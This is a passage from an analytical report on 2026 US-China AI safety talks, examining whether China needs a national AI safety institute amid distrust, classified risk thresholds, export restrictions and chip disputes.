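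Designating an institute would not by itself give Chinese testers much information to exchange about unreleased models. They would first need regular access to those models, as CAISI has through its agreements with American companies. The CAC could probably order Chinese companies to provide that access even if no new body were founded.

Distrust would limit the exchange even if China had such an institute. The United States has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, and China has accused the United States of trying to monopolise the industry, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). When Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a system without access to it, officials in Washington can easily take this as a request for American technology. Chinese officials see American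 laboratories' closeness to the US government as a sign that the companies are part of the national-security state.

American secrecy rules would also be an obstacle. Under the June executive order, the test for deciding which models count as dangerous is classified, because publishing the thresholds could reveal what the United States knows about cyber operations. American officials therefore could not freely share those thresholds with a Chinese institute, even though the first item on the November agenda would require shared thresholds. Asia Society adds that the US government used export rules that summer to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Such a ban would have prevented joint testing of the model.

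The dispute over chips also keeps complicating the talks. In May, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, suggested that separate meetings on chip exports might improve the atmosphere. Instead, the governments put the AI dialogue under their trade mechanism, where chips are hard to avoid. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department, which includes CAISSI, tightened its restrictions again, including on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* nonetheless reports that China's account of the summit included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, so the dispute did not stop the leaders from endorsing more talks.

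The American record with existing Chinese bodies suggests that distrust has been a larger barrier than the lack of an official institute. If the missing institute had been the main problem, American officials could have worked with Shanghai AI Lab or CAICT in the meantime. Asia Society reports that they had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community by June 2026, although a few Chinese experts had joined discussions in San Francisco. The lack of an institute also did not stop the leaders from making political promises on nuclear weapons, the incident channel and military operations, because those promises did not depend on anyone's test results. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press before the September summit that the leaders only needed to "create political space" by acknowledging the risks to both countries.

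China's lack of a counterpart would probably be a bigger problem if relations with the United States improved. Asia Society thinks biological, radiological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest subjects for early technical exchange, since neither government wants third parties to acquire such weapons. It considers cyber risks more sensitive because of accusations of Chinese hacking. The United States could draw on its nuclear agency's experience. China has no publicly known equivalent, and such a body would handle state secrets, which would make it a poor host for foreign scientists. China might need two bodies, as the United States has, and a single institute would not settle who should speak for China.

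### Do the talks give China more reason to create one?

In one respect, the talks with the United States give China less reason to designate an institute. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had wanted one so that China could join other governments' discussions. By September 2026, China was discussing the same subjects with the United States, the most important of those governments, without having an institute or a place in the international network of institutes. These talks were at the level of a vice premier and had both presidents' support. The trade mechanism also lets Chinese negotiators link AI to tariffs and chips, which would be difficult in a meeting of AI testers.

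The American side has also kept changing. Its institute changed its name twice and lost a new director within days, and in September Trump was planning another AI adviser and a new "AI Force". A Chinese official asked to design a counterpart could reasonably have waited to see which American office would be in charge.

On the other hand, the talks have given the Chinese government a practical reason to bring its testers together. If it wants to agree on risk levels or compare tests before release, He Lifeng's trade officials will need help both during and between rounds. Asia Society thinks the dialogue could force China to concentrate its testing in a smaller group of CnAISDA members with more authority, and expects this to take at least one or two years. Asia Society would welcome the change, so its forecast may partly reflect hope.

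This pressure depends on the talks becoming technical, and there was little public sign of that by late November. Trade negotiators can run the dialogue indefinitely if it produces only statements by leaders. If it does turn to definitions and tests, the first evidence will probably be the list of Chinese delegates. Asia Society says it will watch for Zeng Yi, the head of Beijing-AISI. His inclusion would show that the negotiators wanted technical advice, but it would not necessarily make a national institute more likely, because they could bring in experts from several laboratories just for the talks.
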